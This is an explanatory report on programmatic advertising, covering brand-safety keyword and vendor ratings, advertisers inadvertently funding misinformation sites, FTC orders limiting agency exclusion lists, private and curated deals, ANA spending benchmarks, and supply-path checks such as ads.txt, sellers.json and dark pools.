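IAS sells the software that cleared the pages, so it has a reason to show that keywords work badly, and Reuters earns more if advertisers drop them. The examples still show the basic fault. An outdated keyword list can let too much through, as an outdated site list does, but it can also block too much. Phil Andraos, who runs Reuters' digital business, said that some brands added "Paris" to their lists after the Notre Dame fire in 2019 and never removed it. In 2024 those lists blocked coverage of the Paris Olympics.

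It is unclear how many advertisers still do this. Gupta said that blocking by keyword alone accounts for 0.25% of the impressions on IAS's platform, while Andraos said advertisers use extensive keyword lists "in the majority of cases". Both may be right, because Gupta's figure covers every kind of site and counts only blocks where a keyword was the sole reason, while news publishers face the strictest lists.

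The best-known estimate is that overcautious keyword blocking cost US publishers $2.8 billion in advertising in 2019. Smith and colleagues attribute the estimate to the ad-verification company CHEQ, while Andraos attributes it to the marketing group Stagwell. The loss would equal nearly a quarter of the $12 billion that US news publishers earned from digital ads that year. The estimate predates most current page-reading software, so it is weak evidence of losses today.

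### When the vendors disagree

The Reuters test used IAS's ratings as its benchmark, so its result is only as reliable as those ratings. Smith and colleagues, one of whom works at DeepSee, checked how closely IAS's ratings match those of DoubleVerify and Oracle, a third large provider. They collected ratings for 4,352 news articles on 51 websites, most of them from the 250 most popular news domains. The publisher's ad code on these sites exposes the vendors' ratings, which are usually hidden.

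When two vendors had rated the same article, they disagreed 23% of the time on whether it was safe. When all three had rated it, at least one disagreed with the others 42% of the time. Oracle rated one Forbes article about crime unsafe, IAS rated it a low risk for violence and DoubleVerify rated it safe.

Disagreement was worse on individual topics. The vendors' ratings conflicted 87% of the time when at least one vendor had flagged an article for hate speech, and 57% of the time when one had flagged it for death and injury. IAS also contradicted itself, rating the same article unsafe for "Illegal and Recreational Drugs" and safe for "Drugs".

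Overall, 44% of the rated articles were marked unsafe by at least one vendor. Advertisers didn't necessarily avoid all of these, because the count includes low-risk ratings, like the one IAS gave the Forbes article, which many advertisers would accept. The study doesn't establish which vendor was right, since nobody read the articles to settle the disagreements. It does show that switching vendors changes which news an advertiser buys space on, even if its settings stay the same. An advertiser that requires approval from two vendors loses every article on which they disagree.

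### Ads on misinformation sites

Managers can't exclude a site if they don't know their ads run there. Wajeeha Ahmad, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied this problem in *Companies Inadvertently Fund Online Misinformation Despite Consumer Backlash* (Nature, 2024). According to Stanford HAI's article on the study, *Digital Advertisers Often Fund Misinformation Unwittingly* (2024), ad platforms give advertisers a lot of information about who sees their ads but little about what the websites publish.

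Stanford researchers analysed nine million ads from 42,000 advertisers, according to NewsGuard's *Stanford researchers find that 67% of advertisers unknowingly place ads on misinformation* (2024). They found that between 46% and 80% of brands in the leading industries regularly advertised on misinformation sites, and that senior executives seemed unaware of it. NewsGuard sells reliability ratings of news sites to advertisers, so it benefits if they worry about advertising on misinformation sites. According to Stanford's account, the vast majority of the managers surveyed wanted to manage responsibly.

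The researchers also found that participants who learned a company advertised on a misinformation site were likely to turn down a gift voucher for that company, according to Scimex's *Advertisers may be inadvertently funding misinformation*. NewsGuard puts the fall in demand at 13%.

These participants had been told about the ads. A reader who scrolls past a shoe ad beside a false story may not notice the ad or blame the shoe company. The 13% therefore measures the risk when a newspaper or campaign group exposes a placement, as happened to JPMorgan Chase over Hillary 4 Prison. It doesn't measure how a normal, unnoticed placement affects sales.

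One proposal is for platforms to make it easier for advertisers to learn when their ads appear on questionable sites. A delivery report already lists the sites, but it doesn't mark which ones publish falsehoods. Someone has to judge that, and in the United States the big agencies that place many of the ads may no longer do so on their own account.

### What US agencies may no longer exclude

For several years the agencies worked from a common standard set by the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM), which the World Federation of Advertisers ran from 2019. GARM defined risk levels for topics and a "floor" of content unfit for any advertising. Law360's *FTC Focus* (2026), an analysis by two lawyers, summarises an account by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the competition regulator, of how the floor grew. In that account, the floor began with uncontroversial categories such as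 piracy and spam, and GARM added "misinformation" in June 2022.

GARM closed in August 2024, after the social network X sued and a committee of the House of Representatives investigated. A court dismissed X's case in March 2026, according to Campaign Asia's *FTC settles alleged boycott and ‘unlawful collusion’ between WPP, Publicis and Dentsu*.

The FTC took up the issue when Omnicom, an advertising group, bought its rival Interpublic for $13.5 billion. They were the third- and fourth-largest US media-buying agencies, and the FTC approved the deal on condition that they limit their lists. Its *Decision and Order*, issued on 26 September 2025, covers lists based on publishers' political or ideological viewpoints, including judgements that their reporting is misinformation. It also covers lists based on whether a publisher meets a third party's journalistic standards or commits to diversity,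 equity and inclusion.

| Practice | Status under the Omnicom order |
|---|---|
| The agency steers clients' ads with its own list, built on any of these grounds | Forbidden |
| The agency agrees with a third party to steer spending on these grounds | Forbidden |
| A client expressly tells the agency to build a list for it, on any grounds | Allowed |
| The agency offers one client's list to another client | Forbidden, whatever the list's grounds |
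| The agency excludes fraudulent content | Allowed |
| The agency excludes sites for too many ads, or pages for violence | Outside the order's grounds |

The order lasts ten years. A monitor watches compliance for up to five years, and Omnicom must report how often each publisher appears on clients' politically based exclusion lists.

An advertiser can still avoid misinformation sites, but it must now expressly instruct its agency to exclude them, and it can't simply adopt a list the agency built for another client. A large bank can write its own list, but a small retailer that gives no instruction gets no protection of this kind from its agency.

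In April 2026 the FTC and eight states brought a case against three more agency groups, WPP, Publicis and Dentsu, which settled the same day without admitting wrongdoing. The FTC later reached a similar settlement with Havas, the last of the six largest groups to settle. The FTC's *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to GroupM Worldwide LLC* (2026), which binds WPP's media business, differs from Omnicom's order in several details that matter to traders. It permits lists "developed, acquired, or adopted" on a client's instruction, which clearly allows a client to have the agency apply a list bought from a ratings company. Its ban on passing lists between clients applies only to lists built on the forbidden grounds.

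The WPP order also does not cover purchases made by demand-side platforms (DSPs), and it does not require WPP to drop a technology vendor because of the vendor's own policies. A DSP may therefore keep refusing sites for all its buyers, even on grounds that the order bars WPP from using.

The FTC alleges that from 2018 the agencies used GARM and a US trade association to agree on a common standard instead of competing to offer clients better ones. In the complaint, quoted in Legal Newsline's *FTC takes action against ad giants for avoiding certain sites*, it argues that competition would have produced cheaper and "more innovative brand-safety tools". According to Law360, the FTC cites an executive who described GARM as a place where agencies left their competitive relationships "at the door", and messages from late 2024 about waiting to see how the election turned out. The FTC adds that lost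 advertising may force publishers to cut what they offer readers. The settlements ended the case before any court had tested this evidence.

An agreement among rivals not to buy from certain sellers is a familiar antitrust problem, whatever the sellers publish. The order also stops an agency that acts alone from using a misinformation list to place clients' ads, which is difficult to reconcile with the FTC's own argument that agencies should compete on brand safety. An agency that built a better misinformation filter could use it only for clients who asked, and couldn't offer one client's finished list to another.

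*A First Amendment Win*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank, argues that the FTC had another motive, to punish NewsGuard for its ratings of conservative outlets. The draft order of June 2025 did not ban relying on third-party standards. The FTC added the ban after Newsmax, a conservative outlet with a low NewsGuard score, asked for it. R Street also points to a November 2024 post in which Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, accused NewsGuard of leading "collusive ad-boycotts". Public Knowledge's *The FTC’s Consent Order in the Omnicom Ad Agency Merger* instead objects that the order overlooks much more likely harms from a merger of two such large agencies.

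The FTC had also demanded nearly all of NewsGuard's records since its founding in 2018. NewsGuard (2026) sued in February. The FTC denied that the demand was retaliation and said NewsGuard had not shown that it would deter an ordinary speaker or that NewsGuard's ratings had prompted it. MediaPost's *FTC Withdraws Demand For Information From NewsGuard* reports that the FTC withdrew the demand on 17 April, saying its settlements with the agencies had resolved the matter. Mondaq's *FTC Settles With Watchdog Journalism Non-Profit Media Matters for America* reports that in May the FTC settled with Media Matters, a watchdog group that had won a preliminary injunction against a similar demand.

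The limits on agencies remain. Judge Dabney Friedrich denied NewsGuard's request for a preliminary injunction (U.S. Press Freedom Tracker), and NewsGuard appealed. In August the FTC argued that neither the withdrawn demand nor the merger order had caused irreparable harm (Perlman, 2026, *FTC Tells DC Circ. No Harm From Dropped NewsGuard Probe*). The appeal judges pressed NewsGuard's lawyer on the same point at a hearing on 6 October (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*).

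## Buying through private deals

In a private deal, a buyer and a seller agree on terms in advance, and the seller's software then marks each slot the agreement covers. A site list only filters the slots that sellers offer. Publishers wanted private deals so they could reserve some slots, prices and priority for chosen buyers, which an open auction doesn't allow because it treats all bidders alike.

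### How a deal ID works

Each private deal is identified by a deal ID, a string of characters. *Explaining deal ID* (Rijo, 2026) gives the example of a publisher that agrees to sell sports video to an agency at a CPM of at least $12. The publisher's SSP generates the ID, and the agency accepts it in its DSP and attaches it to a line item. Whenever a matching slot comes up, the SSP adds the ID to the bid request. The DSP finds the line item with that ID, checks the campaign's other settings and, if it bids, includes the ID in its reply. The exchange then applies the agreed terms, so it rejects a bid of $11 and accepts one of $13, though the $13 bid may still have to beat others.

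For years traders typed in deal IDs from emails by hand, and a single wrong character stopped the deal from working. Some platforms now synchronise the IDs automatically.

Only the deal ID is required in the bid request. The seller can add the minimum price, the buyer accounts (seats) that may bid, and the type of auction. *Deal Object*, from the technical documentation of the SSP TripleLift, lists three pricing rules, under which the winner pays its own bid, a price that depends on the runner-up's bid, or a fixed price agreed beforehand. According to Index Exchange's *Deal configuration options in an OpenRTB integration*, a seller can also send the ID without any of the terms. The DSP then relies on its own record of them, and if that record shows an old, lower floor, it may bid below the current one.

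One slot can carry several deals. The sample request in The MediaGrid's *Private Marketplace Object* has one deal with a $2.50 floor, only for the buyer with seat number 58, and another with a $2 floor that names no buyer. The sample also includes a setting that limits the auction to bids made under these deals. If the seller leaves it off, the exchange accepts every bid, according to TripleLift's *Pmp Object*, so other buyers can still bid for the slot in the open auction.

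### What people negotiate in each kind of deal

| Deal | What people settle | What the software decides |
|---|---|---|
| Private auction | Which buyers may enter, and the floor | Whether to bid on each slot, and how much |
| Preferred deal | A fixed price for one buyer, who gets the first look | Whether to take each slot at that price |
| Guaranteed deal | A fixed price and a fixed number of impressions | Which slots fill the order, but not whether to buy |
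| Curated deal | Which package to buy; the curator picks the publishers, the data and its own fee | Whether to bid and how much, and sometimes what the package contains |

Of the private deals, a private auction changes the DSP's bidding least. The DSP still estimates what each slot is worth and may shade its bid, but it faces fewer rivals and usually a higher floor price. In a preferred deal the price is already agreed, so the DSP only compares it with its estimate, and the buyer doesn't have to take a set number of slots.

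*Explaining programmatic guaranteed deals* (Rijo, 2026) describes a guaranteed deal as one in which one buyer and one publisher fix the price and volume in advance and use the automated systems only to deliver the order. The bid request can mark the deal as one on which the DSP must bid. The buyer is certain of the volume but gives up the chance to refuse a weak slot. Traders bought blocks of space in a similar way before there were auctions for single impressions, and the negotiator makes most of the decisions that a DSP would otherwise make.

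Curation adds a third party, the curator, which *Explaining curation* (Rijo, 2026) describes as a company that defines a package of slots, often from many publishers, by site, app, place, subject or audience. An SSP issues a deal ID for the package, and the buyer enters it in whichever DSP it uses. SSPs, data companies, agencies and retailers with customer data act as curators. Buyers still set the bid and the frequency cap, but the curator chooses which slots they are offered.

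The main argument for curation is that it reduces the loss of audience data. Each time one platform passes an audience list to another, 40% to 70% of the viewers' identifiers fail to match, according to industry analyses that Rijo cites. A curator that applies the data inside the SSP avoids some of these transfers. Deals may also help a buyer reach slots its DSP would otherwise never receive. In AdExchanger's *Stop Buying Lemons, With SWYM.ai*, Ravi Patel, who runs a company that filters bid requests, estimates that the largest DSPs receive about 40% of the available supply and smaller ones 20% to 25%. Patel sells an alternative to curation, and he describes curation as packaging an audience, attaching a deal ID and adding a markup.

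In some packages, a model now selects the ad slots, so the buyer chooses a model rather than a set of sites. Pucci (2026), in *How Cognitiv is Bringing Deep Learning to Real-Time Programmatic Curation*, interviews an executive at Cognitiv, a company whose models take under 10 milliseconds to score each slot's chance of leading to a sale. Slots that score high enough get the deal ID.

Software is also taking over part of the search and negotiation. *From Supply Discovery to Activation* (2026), by the SSP Magnite, describes an AI agent that reads a campaign brief, searches publishers' packages and recommends some, leaving final approval to the buyer. The data company Optable offers something similar. In a sponsored article, AdExchanger's *Optable's Agentic Marketplace Bets That AI Agents Can Return More Dollars* (2026), an agency chief says one campaign went from briefing to final checks in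 about 30 minutes. Neither company reports how the ads performed, so the gain they have shown is time saved for traders.

### How much spending goes through deals

Reed Smith's *Optimizing the mix between open marketplace and private marketplace buys* notes that 59% of spending in the ANA's 2023 study went through the open marketplace, which leaves 41% for private deals. The ANA's later benchmark, a quarterly audit of participating advertisers' log-level data, has shown much higher shares for private deals, followed by a sudden drop.

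| Period | Share through deals | How the ANA computed it | Advertisers supplying data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 82.6% and 87.8% | Total spending; median advertiser | 21 |
| Q3 2025 | 81.6% and 88.8% | Total spending; median advertiser | 21 |
| Q4 2025 | Over 92% | Median | 35 |
| Q1 2026 | 61.1% and 62.2% | Better and worse halves of advertisers; method not stated | 66 |

The 81.6% in ANA's *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* for the third quarter of 2025 is a share of total spending, so large advertisers dominate it. The median is the share for the middle advertiser when advertisers are ranked by share, whatever their size. Suppose one company spends $10 million, half of it through deals, and two others spend $1 million each, one putting 90% through deals and the other 95%. Deals then account for 57% of total spending, but the median share is 90%.

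The two measures can move in opposite directions. Between the second and third quarters of 2025, the share of total spending fell by one point to 81.6%, while the median rose by one. ANA (2025) nevertheless presented the 81.6% as "reaffirming the shift" to private deals. A quarter earlier, ANA (2025) had announced that deals took nearly 88% "of all programmatic spend", but 87.8% was the median and the share of all spending was 82.6%.

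ANA (2026) reported that deals made up over 92% of "median spend" in the fourth quarter, a little over three points above the previous median of 88.8%. Comparing the new figure with 81.6% would overstate the rise as eleven points.

The figures of 61% and 62% come from a table in ANA's *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* for the first quarter of 2026 that splits the advertisers into two halves. They are hard to reconcile with the earlier figures. Connected TV (CTV), television delivered over the internet, took 47.5% of spending that quarter, and in earlier quarters nearly all CTV spending had gone through deals. If that was still true and the percentages are shares of total spending, only about 27% of web and mobile spending went through deals, compared with 65% two quarters before.

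A drop this steep, from 92% to 62%, is possible because the participants had changed. The number of advertisers supplying data had tripled since the third quarter while total spending rose only from $142 million to $160 million, so average spending per participant fell from $6.8 million to $2.4 million. The ANA may also have averaged the advertisers' percentages, which would count a small company that buys mostly web ads as much as a large television advertiser. Either way, the drop isn't evidence that advertisers abandoned deals. Fiducia's *ANA Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026), the announcement for the second quarter of 2026, gives no share for deals.

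### Whether a deal gives the buyer control

The ANA sorts advertisers by how much of their spending reaches ads that are measurable, viewable, free of invalid traffic and not on MFA sites. In the first quarter of 2026, 54.0% of the top half's spending reached such ads, compared with 32.1% for the bottom half. The top half bought slightly less through deals (61.1% versus 62.2%), which suggests that buying through deals is not enough to secure good slots.

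The same ANA report claims that the better half makes "greater use of curated marketplace deals". That could be true of curated deals alone, but the table doesn't separate them from other deals, and elsewhere the ANA calls the two halves' shares comparable. The halves differed more clearly in how many sites and apps they used, 32,998 for the better half and 67,049 for the worse. In the second quarter the better half still used about 19,000 fewer, according to Fiducia.

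This comparison can't show that deals are useless, because advertisers chose whether to use them. The sorting is also doubtful for television. ANA later reported that measured viewability on identical CTV slots can range from 0% to 100%, depending on the measuring equipment. An advertiser with poor measurement could land in the worse half even if it chose its deals carefully.

In the 2023 study, MFA sites took 26.8% of open-marketplace impressions, 19.8% of impressions in deals that covered more than 500 sites, and 1.3% in deals that covered 11 to 500. To explain the high share in the largest deals, Reed Smith cites Tom Triscari, an industry analyst, who says sellers sometimes mix poor sites with good ones to keep the average price low.

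MFA has shrunk considerably since then. In the third quarter of 2025 it accounted for 1.40% of open-marketplace spending and 0.41% of deal spending, so avoiding MFA is now a weaker reason to pay for a deal.

Deals can also cover a large number of sites. In that quarter, the ANA counted 19,122 sites and apps in private deals and 21,870 in the open marketplace. No sales team negotiates with 19,000 publishers individually, so many of those sites must have come in bundles. In CTV, deals carried more than 99% of spending, so a buyer's use of a deal is almost no evidence of how selective it was.

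### Deals that never deliver

A deal can exist in both platforms and still result in no purchases. The DSP's counts of requests, bids and wins for that deal usually narrow down the cause.

If the DSP receives no requests, the problem probably occurs before they reach it. Someone may have mistyped the deal ID, the publisher may have few matching ad slots, or a traffic filter may have dropped the requests. If requests arrive but the DSP doesn't bid, the campaign's settings are the likely cause. The agency in the sports-video example might have targeted one city and one age group within the deal, leaving hardly anyone to show the ad to.

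The floor can have the same effect. An advertiser that values a click at $2 can meet a $12 floor only where its model predicts at least six clicks per thousand impressions. If the model predicts two, the DSP never bids, and the advertiser has negotiated access to slots that it can't buy under its own pricing rule.

If the DSP bids but doesn't win, other buyers may be outbidding it, or the deal may lack the priority the buyer thought it had. Publishers that call several exchanges at once have to give a deal priority in their own ad server by adding an entry that looks for the deal's marker. Without that entry, the deal doesn't get the promised priority.

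### The same slots under different labels

Jounce Media analysed 1.5 billion bid requests from 44 exchanges in March 2025. The average request carried 3.5 deal IDs, and only 18.6% of the opportunities to bid were purely open auction, according to Rijo. The rest came with at least one deal attached, though many of those may also have been available without a deal, since a request can offer both.

This makes the share of money spent through deals a poor measure of control. If an advertiser moves its budget from the open marketplace to a large bundle on the same sites, its deal share may jump from 20% to 80% while the same readers see its ads on the same pages. The deal may raise the price without narrowing where the ads run.

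A buyer can use log-level data to check whether a private deal provides slots it couldn't get in the open marketplace. It looks for open-marketplace purchases on the same sites and in the same sizes as the impressions it bought under the deal, then compares prices and results. A large overlap suggests that the deal is mainly a different way to pay for slots the buyer could already get, but doesn't prove it, because two slots on one site may differ in position or audience.

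### Bundles and fees that buyers can't see

W&V's *Media* (2026), a guest article in the German trade press, describes how agencies used to buy curated deals. They emailed a curator a description of the audience or the campaign's goals and got back a spreadsheet of deals, with no detail about what each contained. The article presents newer self-service tools as the solution because they let buyers see costs, data sources and inventory.

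If a bundle has a fixed list of sites, the curator can give the buyer that list. When a model picks the bundle's contents slot by slot, there is no complete list beforehand, but the buyer can still put its own inclusion list on the campaign, so that the DSP refuses slots on other sites, and check afterwards where the ads ran. Reed Smith recommends log-level data for that check. If an advertiser can't get that data, Reed Smith recommends a contract that entitles it to reports showing the seller or SSP, the ad types and the impressions for each site.

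The curator's fee is harder to find because it is usually included in the price. On Google's platform, Rijo explains, the curator sets a fee for the package and Google subtracts it from the bid before the auction. Suppose a buyer bids $6, the fee is 15%, and the publisher's floor is $5.50. Only $5.10 reaches the auction, so the bid fails even though the buyer offered more than the floor. On the buyer's screen, the deal appears not to deliver.

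The IAB Tech Lab, which writes the industry's technical standards, advises against taking an undisclosed margin out of deal bids. In December 2025 it published a draft standard with fields for the curator's name and the type of fee (percentage, flat, CPM or none), which would at least let buyers see whom they are paying.

It is uncertain how many buyers lack this information. TripleLift (2026) surveyed 223 advertisers in the United States and Britain, and 60% said they didn't know what they were paying for curation. 81% named deals that fell short of expectations as a top challenge, while 99% called curation important to their strategy. TripleLift sells curation, and its product chief used the results to argue that buyers should move more decisions to the seller's side, where TripleLift operates.

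TripleLift doesn't explain in its announcement how it recruited the respondents. Some may also not know a fee because their agency handles it, so the 60% doesn't measure how many curators hide their charges. TripleLift also says that 20% of programmatic traffic is invalid or low-value, which is hard to reconcile with the ANA's audit, where invalid traffic and MFA together took about 1.3% of spending in early 2026. TripleLift may be using a much broader definition, or counting traffic that buyers never bought.

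### One slot at two prices

Suppose a news site offers the top banner on an article in the open auction with a floor of $2 per thousand impressions, and the same request carries a deal with a floor of $6. The best rival bid in the open auction is $3.40. A retailer that bids $3.50 there wins and pays $3.50. Under the deal, it would pay at least $6 for the same impression.

With $10,000, the retailer can buy about 2.9 million impressions at the open price or 1.7 million at the deal floor. To break even, an impression bought through the deal has to be worth 71% more than one bought at the open price.

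Priority alone rarely justifies that. If a rival raises its bid to $5, the retailer can bid $5.10 in the open auction and still pay less than $6. Priority is worth paying for only when the deal wins against rival bids above $6. If the publisher keeps the slot out of the open auction, there is no lower price to compare, and the retailer has to decide whether the slot is worth $6 or the money would be better spent on another site.

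Data is a better justification, if it works. Suppose one impression in 50,000 shown to ordinary readers leads to an order, so an order costs $175 at the open price. If the deal's data picks out readers who order at twice that rate, an order costs $150 and the deal is the better buy. If those readers place only one order per 40,000 impressions, an order costs $240. The deal breaks even at about one order per 29,000 impressions. The retailer should measure the rate itself, because the company selling the data benefits from a high figure.

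A deal may also select better positions than the retailer would get by bidding across the whole site. The ANA's averages for the third quarter of 2025 suggest that such gains are modest. Ads cost $6.08 CPM through deals and $3.43 in the open marketplace. Per thousand ads that met the ANA's quality tests, the cost was $8.77 through deals and $5.56 in the open marketplace. Given the share of deal ads that met those tests, deals would have had to cost about $3.85 CPM to match the open marketplace's cost per quality ad. Audience data, scarce formats, certainty of delivery or the buyer's wish to support a publisher would have to account for the remaining $2 or more of the deal price.

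The ANA puts the open marketplace's advantage in cost per good ad at 44%, but its own figures give 37%. The 44% is the gap in ordinary CPM. Television may account for part of the premium for private deals. Deals averaged $9.88 across all environments that quarter, but $7.73 on web and mobile, against $3.48 in the open marketplace. To judge whether its own deal is worth the money, a buyer should therefore compare prices on the same sites and in the same format.

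## Choosing the route by which a slot is bought

A private deal settles the terms of a purchase, while the supply path determines which companies handle it and take a share of the price. Most slots are on sale through several companies at once, so a buyer who wants an ad on a certain page can often choose which company to buy it through. The industry calls this choice supply-path optimization (SPO).

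### How one banner becomes 19 requests

Publishers used to offer a slot to one intermediary at a time. With header bidding, they call several SSPs at once. Each SSP holds its own auction and sends back its highest bid, and the publisher takes the best of them. Header bidding increased the number of requests DSPs receive at a time from one to around 20, according to Digiday's *Why supply-path optimization hasn’t lived up to its promise* (about 2019).

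Resellers, which sell other companies' slots through their own accounts at an exchange, add more requests. Small publishers turn to them when a large exchange won't give them an account, and bigger publishers may hope another seller will bring another buyer. Exchanges also sell to each other, and Digiday reported that almost all exchanges carried some resold slots.

Suppose a recipe site has one banner on a page. Its software calls six SSPs, and two of them send their request twice to improve the odds that a DSP picks it up. Two resellers each offer the same banner through four of the six SSPs. One of these resellers also passes the banner to a third, which offers it through three of the SSPs. A DSP connected to all six SSPs could receive 19 requests for one banner.

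Each paid company along the way keeps a percentage of whatever reaches it. Bădică and Bădică (2026), in *Optimizing Multi-Tier Intermediation in Programmatic Advertising*, write the result as a product:

publisher's share = (1 − first fee) × (1 − second fee) × (1 − third fee) …

The table applies the formula to the recipe site. It assumes that every company keeps 15%, and it leaves out the DSP's own fee.

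| Route from publisher to DSP | Requests | Companies paid | Left of $1 for the publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP only | 8 | 1 | $0.85 |
| Reseller, then SSP | 8 | 2 | $0.72 |
| Two resellers, then SSP | 3 | 3 | $0.61 |

On a bid of $4 CPM, the publisher would receive $3.40 with no reseller, $2.89 through one reseller or $2.46 through two. If it accepts nothing below $2.80, the bid through two resellers fails. To get $3.40 to the publisher, the buyer would have to bid $4.71 through one reseller or $5.54 through two.

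Bădică and Bădică also cite an industry estimate that fees and "structural friction" absorb up to 59% of advertisers' spending. If each company took 15%, it would take between five and six intermediaries to absorb that much. Either real fees are much higher, or the estimate includes other losses, such as the DSP's fee.

The publisher normally takes the bid that pays it most, which favours the direct route if the buyer bids the same amount everywhere. But a DSP that shades its bids separately for each exchange may offer $4 on the direct route and $4.90 on the resold one. After fees, the publisher would receive $3.40 from the direct bid or $3.54 from the resold one, so the resold bid wins and the buyer pays 90 cents more for the same banner.

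Duplicate requests persist partly because the average DSP accepts only about one web request in ten. If a DSP picked requests at random at that rate, a slot offered once would have a 10% chance of reaching it, and a slot offered 19 times would have an 86% chance. Real filters aren't random, but a publisher still gains by sending another copy whenever the filter evaluates each request separately.

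Under the same assumption, about 30% of the time the DSP would receive the recipe site's banner only through resellers. The buyer would then pay for a longer route even though a direct one existed, because the direct requests never reached the DSP.

### Checking a route against three records

Until 2017, a buyer had no standard way to check whether a company offering a slot had the right to sell it. The IAB Tech Lab has since introduced three records that a DSP can compare.

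| Record | Who writes it | What it contains | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| ads.txt (app-ads.txt for apps) | The publisher, on its own website | The exchange accounts that may sell its slots, each marked DIRECT or RESELLER | Who really controls an account, or which page a slot is on |
| sellers.json | The exchange or reseller | Each account's number, and usually its owner's name and domain, with the owner's type (publisher, intermediary or both) | That every site using the account belongs to its owner |
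| Supply-chain object | Each paid seller adds an entry as the request passes through | The selling systems and account numbers in order, and a flag for whether the list goes back to the site's owner | That the entries are true, or that no unpaid company handled the request |

The first two are public files. Only companies that receive the bid request see the third.

Suppose an exchange offers the DSP the recipe site's banner slot through a reseller. The supply-chain object should have two entries, one for the recipe site's account at the reseller and one for the reseller's account at the exchange. The DSP looks up the second account in the exchange's sellers.json and finds the reseller. It looks up the first in the reseller's sellers.json and finds the recipe site. Then it checks that the site's ads.txt lists both accounts.

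An honest site can fail this test by leaving a seller out of its ads.txt. Google's *Bid transparency with the SupplyChain object* describes small publishers whose slots a larger partner sells through its own Google account. The small publisher has to list both the partner and that partner's Google account in its ads.txt. If it lists only the Google account, the chain still counts as complete, but buyers may treat the slot as unauthorised.

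Sellers.json files can also be incomplete. An account holder can mark its entry in Google's file as confidential, which removes its name and domain. Exchanges were slow to publish the files, and did so widely only after The Trade Desk, a large independent DSP, demanded it of the exchanges it bought from. By late September of that year, 34 of the 50 most widely adopted exchanges had a file, according to a Jounce Media count reported in Digiday.

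The supply-chain object lists only companies that handle the money. According to Google's page, it leaves out, for example, header-bidding software that runs in the viewer's browser. In June 2026 the IAB Tech Lab proposed a version that also lists companies that control a request without being paid for the slot, as TV Technology's *IAB Tech Lab Releases SupplyChain v1.1* (2026) reports. The Lab took public comments until 21 August.

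Chains will look longer under the new version even if the route stays the same. A buyer who prefers the fewest entries would then penalise the sellers that disclose the most. Rob Hazan of The Trade Desk argues in the same article that a long, accurate chain is better for buyers than a short one that hides companies.

### Barred sites that sell through someone else's account

All three records can agree and still fail to protect a buyer, because they identify accounts and one account can serve many sites. A company that owns several sites usually sells ad space on all of them through one account, which is called pooling. In a "dark pool", sites with unrelated owners share an account.

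Vekaria, Nithyanand and Shafiq (2022), in *The Inventory is Dark and Full of Misinformation*, use an invented publisher, sportsnews.example, to explain how a site can sell ads through another publisher's account. An exchange has checked the publisher and given it an account. The publisher then lets fakesportsnews.example, which the exchange would have refused, use the account number for a share of the revenue. The fake site lists that number in its own ads.txt and marks it DIRECT. The DSP finds the number in both the site's file and the exchange's, so it bids.

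A careful DSP might detect that the exchange's file names a different site as the account's owner. But if it rejected every such mismatch, it would also reject nbanews.example, which the same publisher does own.

Resellers' accounts create another loophole. If a reseller sells for both a decent site and a barred one, a request from the barred site can carry the decent site's address and still pass the check, because the decent site's ads.txt lists the reseller's account. An inclusion list would let the request through too.

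A barred site can't earn money just by copying a stranger's account number, because the exchange pays the account's holder. To get paid, it needs a willing partner or a reseller that doesn't check closely.

To measure how common this is, the researchers collected ads.txt files in February 2022 from about 20,000 of the 100,000 most popular domains. They found 79,000 pools, meaning account numbers that more than one domain listed, and 11% of them included at least one of 669 known misinformation sites. Of the pools with a misinformation site, 85% contained sites with different owners, compared with 41% of the other pools.

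The files alone don't prove that anyone sold ads this way, since a site can list any account number. The researchers therefore loaded each misinformation site twice in an automated browser and searched the ad traffic for account numbers. They found 297 shared accounts in use across 38 exchanges. They could show that 203 were shared by sites with unrelated owners and 15 by sites with the same owner, but they could not classify the other 79. Google had issued 120 of the 297 account numbers and PubMatic 48.

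Faulty records are common on ordinary sites too. The researchers found account numbers missing from the exchange's file at a rate of 83% among misinformation sites and 65% among ordinary sites of similar popularity. So a mismatch alone is weak evidence against a site.

The researchers also recorded ads from 55 well-known brands on the misinformation sites. More than half of the sites in a dark pool carried such ads, compared with less than a third of the others. Bigger sites may be more likely both to join pools and to attract brands, so pooling may not explain the whole gap. The researchers wrote to all 55 brands and 11 replied. Eight said they had not known or intended that their ads would appear there, and four said they were paying for a brand-safety service at the time. One brand reported that the site carrying its ad was missing from its DSP's logs, and suspected a dark pool.

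For that brand, adding the site to an exclusion list would have done nothing, because the DSP never received the site's name. Exchanges are better placed to act. In a nine-month follow-up, Vekaria, Nithyanand and Shafiq (*Towards Multi-Stakeholder Vulnerability Notifications in the Ad-Tech Supply Chain*, 2024) emailed 1,700 publishers, 644 ad networks (a term that here includes exchanges and SSPs) and 635 advertisers about dark pools they were part of. Of the ad networks notified, 81.6% fixed pools in their own network. This is a share of companies, so it doesn't show what share of the pools disappeared. Notifying publishers resolved the fewest pools.

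Google has since partly fixed this problem. When a partner sells for smaller publishers, the partner must now give Google each publisher's own account number, and the supply-chain object has an entry for the small publisher as well as the partner. A buyer can then block one site in the pool without blocking the others, but still has to trust the partner to enter the right number.

### Cutting the number of exchanges

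Before choosing supply paths, a trader pulls a report of spending by exchange and type of seller to see which paths the campaign already uses. Google's DSP, for instance, can break purchases down into those from direct sellers, resellers and publishers without an ads.txt file. With log-level data that includes the supply-chain object, the trader can also group purchases by complete route and compare what the campaign paid for the same site on each.

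Next come the unauthorised sellers, which Google's DSP already screens out for every campaign. According to Google's *Authorized Digital Sellers*, it checks every seller in the chain against the publisher's file and refuses the slot if one is missing or the chain is empty. A person decides what happens to the rest:

| Setting | Direct sellers | Resellers | Publishers with no file |
|---|---|---|---|
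| Authorized Direct Sellers only | Yes | No | No |
| Authorized Direct Sellers and Resellers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Authorized and Non-Participating Publishers | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Google's page lists the second option as the default for new campaigns, but a table further down marks the first, so a trader who has never opened the setting can't be sure whether the campaign buys resold slots.

The setting doesn't always apply on connected TV (CTV). The DSP bids on CTV devices that don't support app-ads.txt "regardless of the advertiser's targeting criteria", according to the same page, so a trader who chooses direct sellers only may still buy from unverified sellers.

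A buyer who uses only direct sellers also loses access to ad formats available only from certain resellers, and to small publishers that sell only through resellers. "An SPO strategy can't be to turn off all resellers," Chris Kane of Jounce Media told Digiday. It is safer to cut resold routes to publishers that the campaign can already reach directly.

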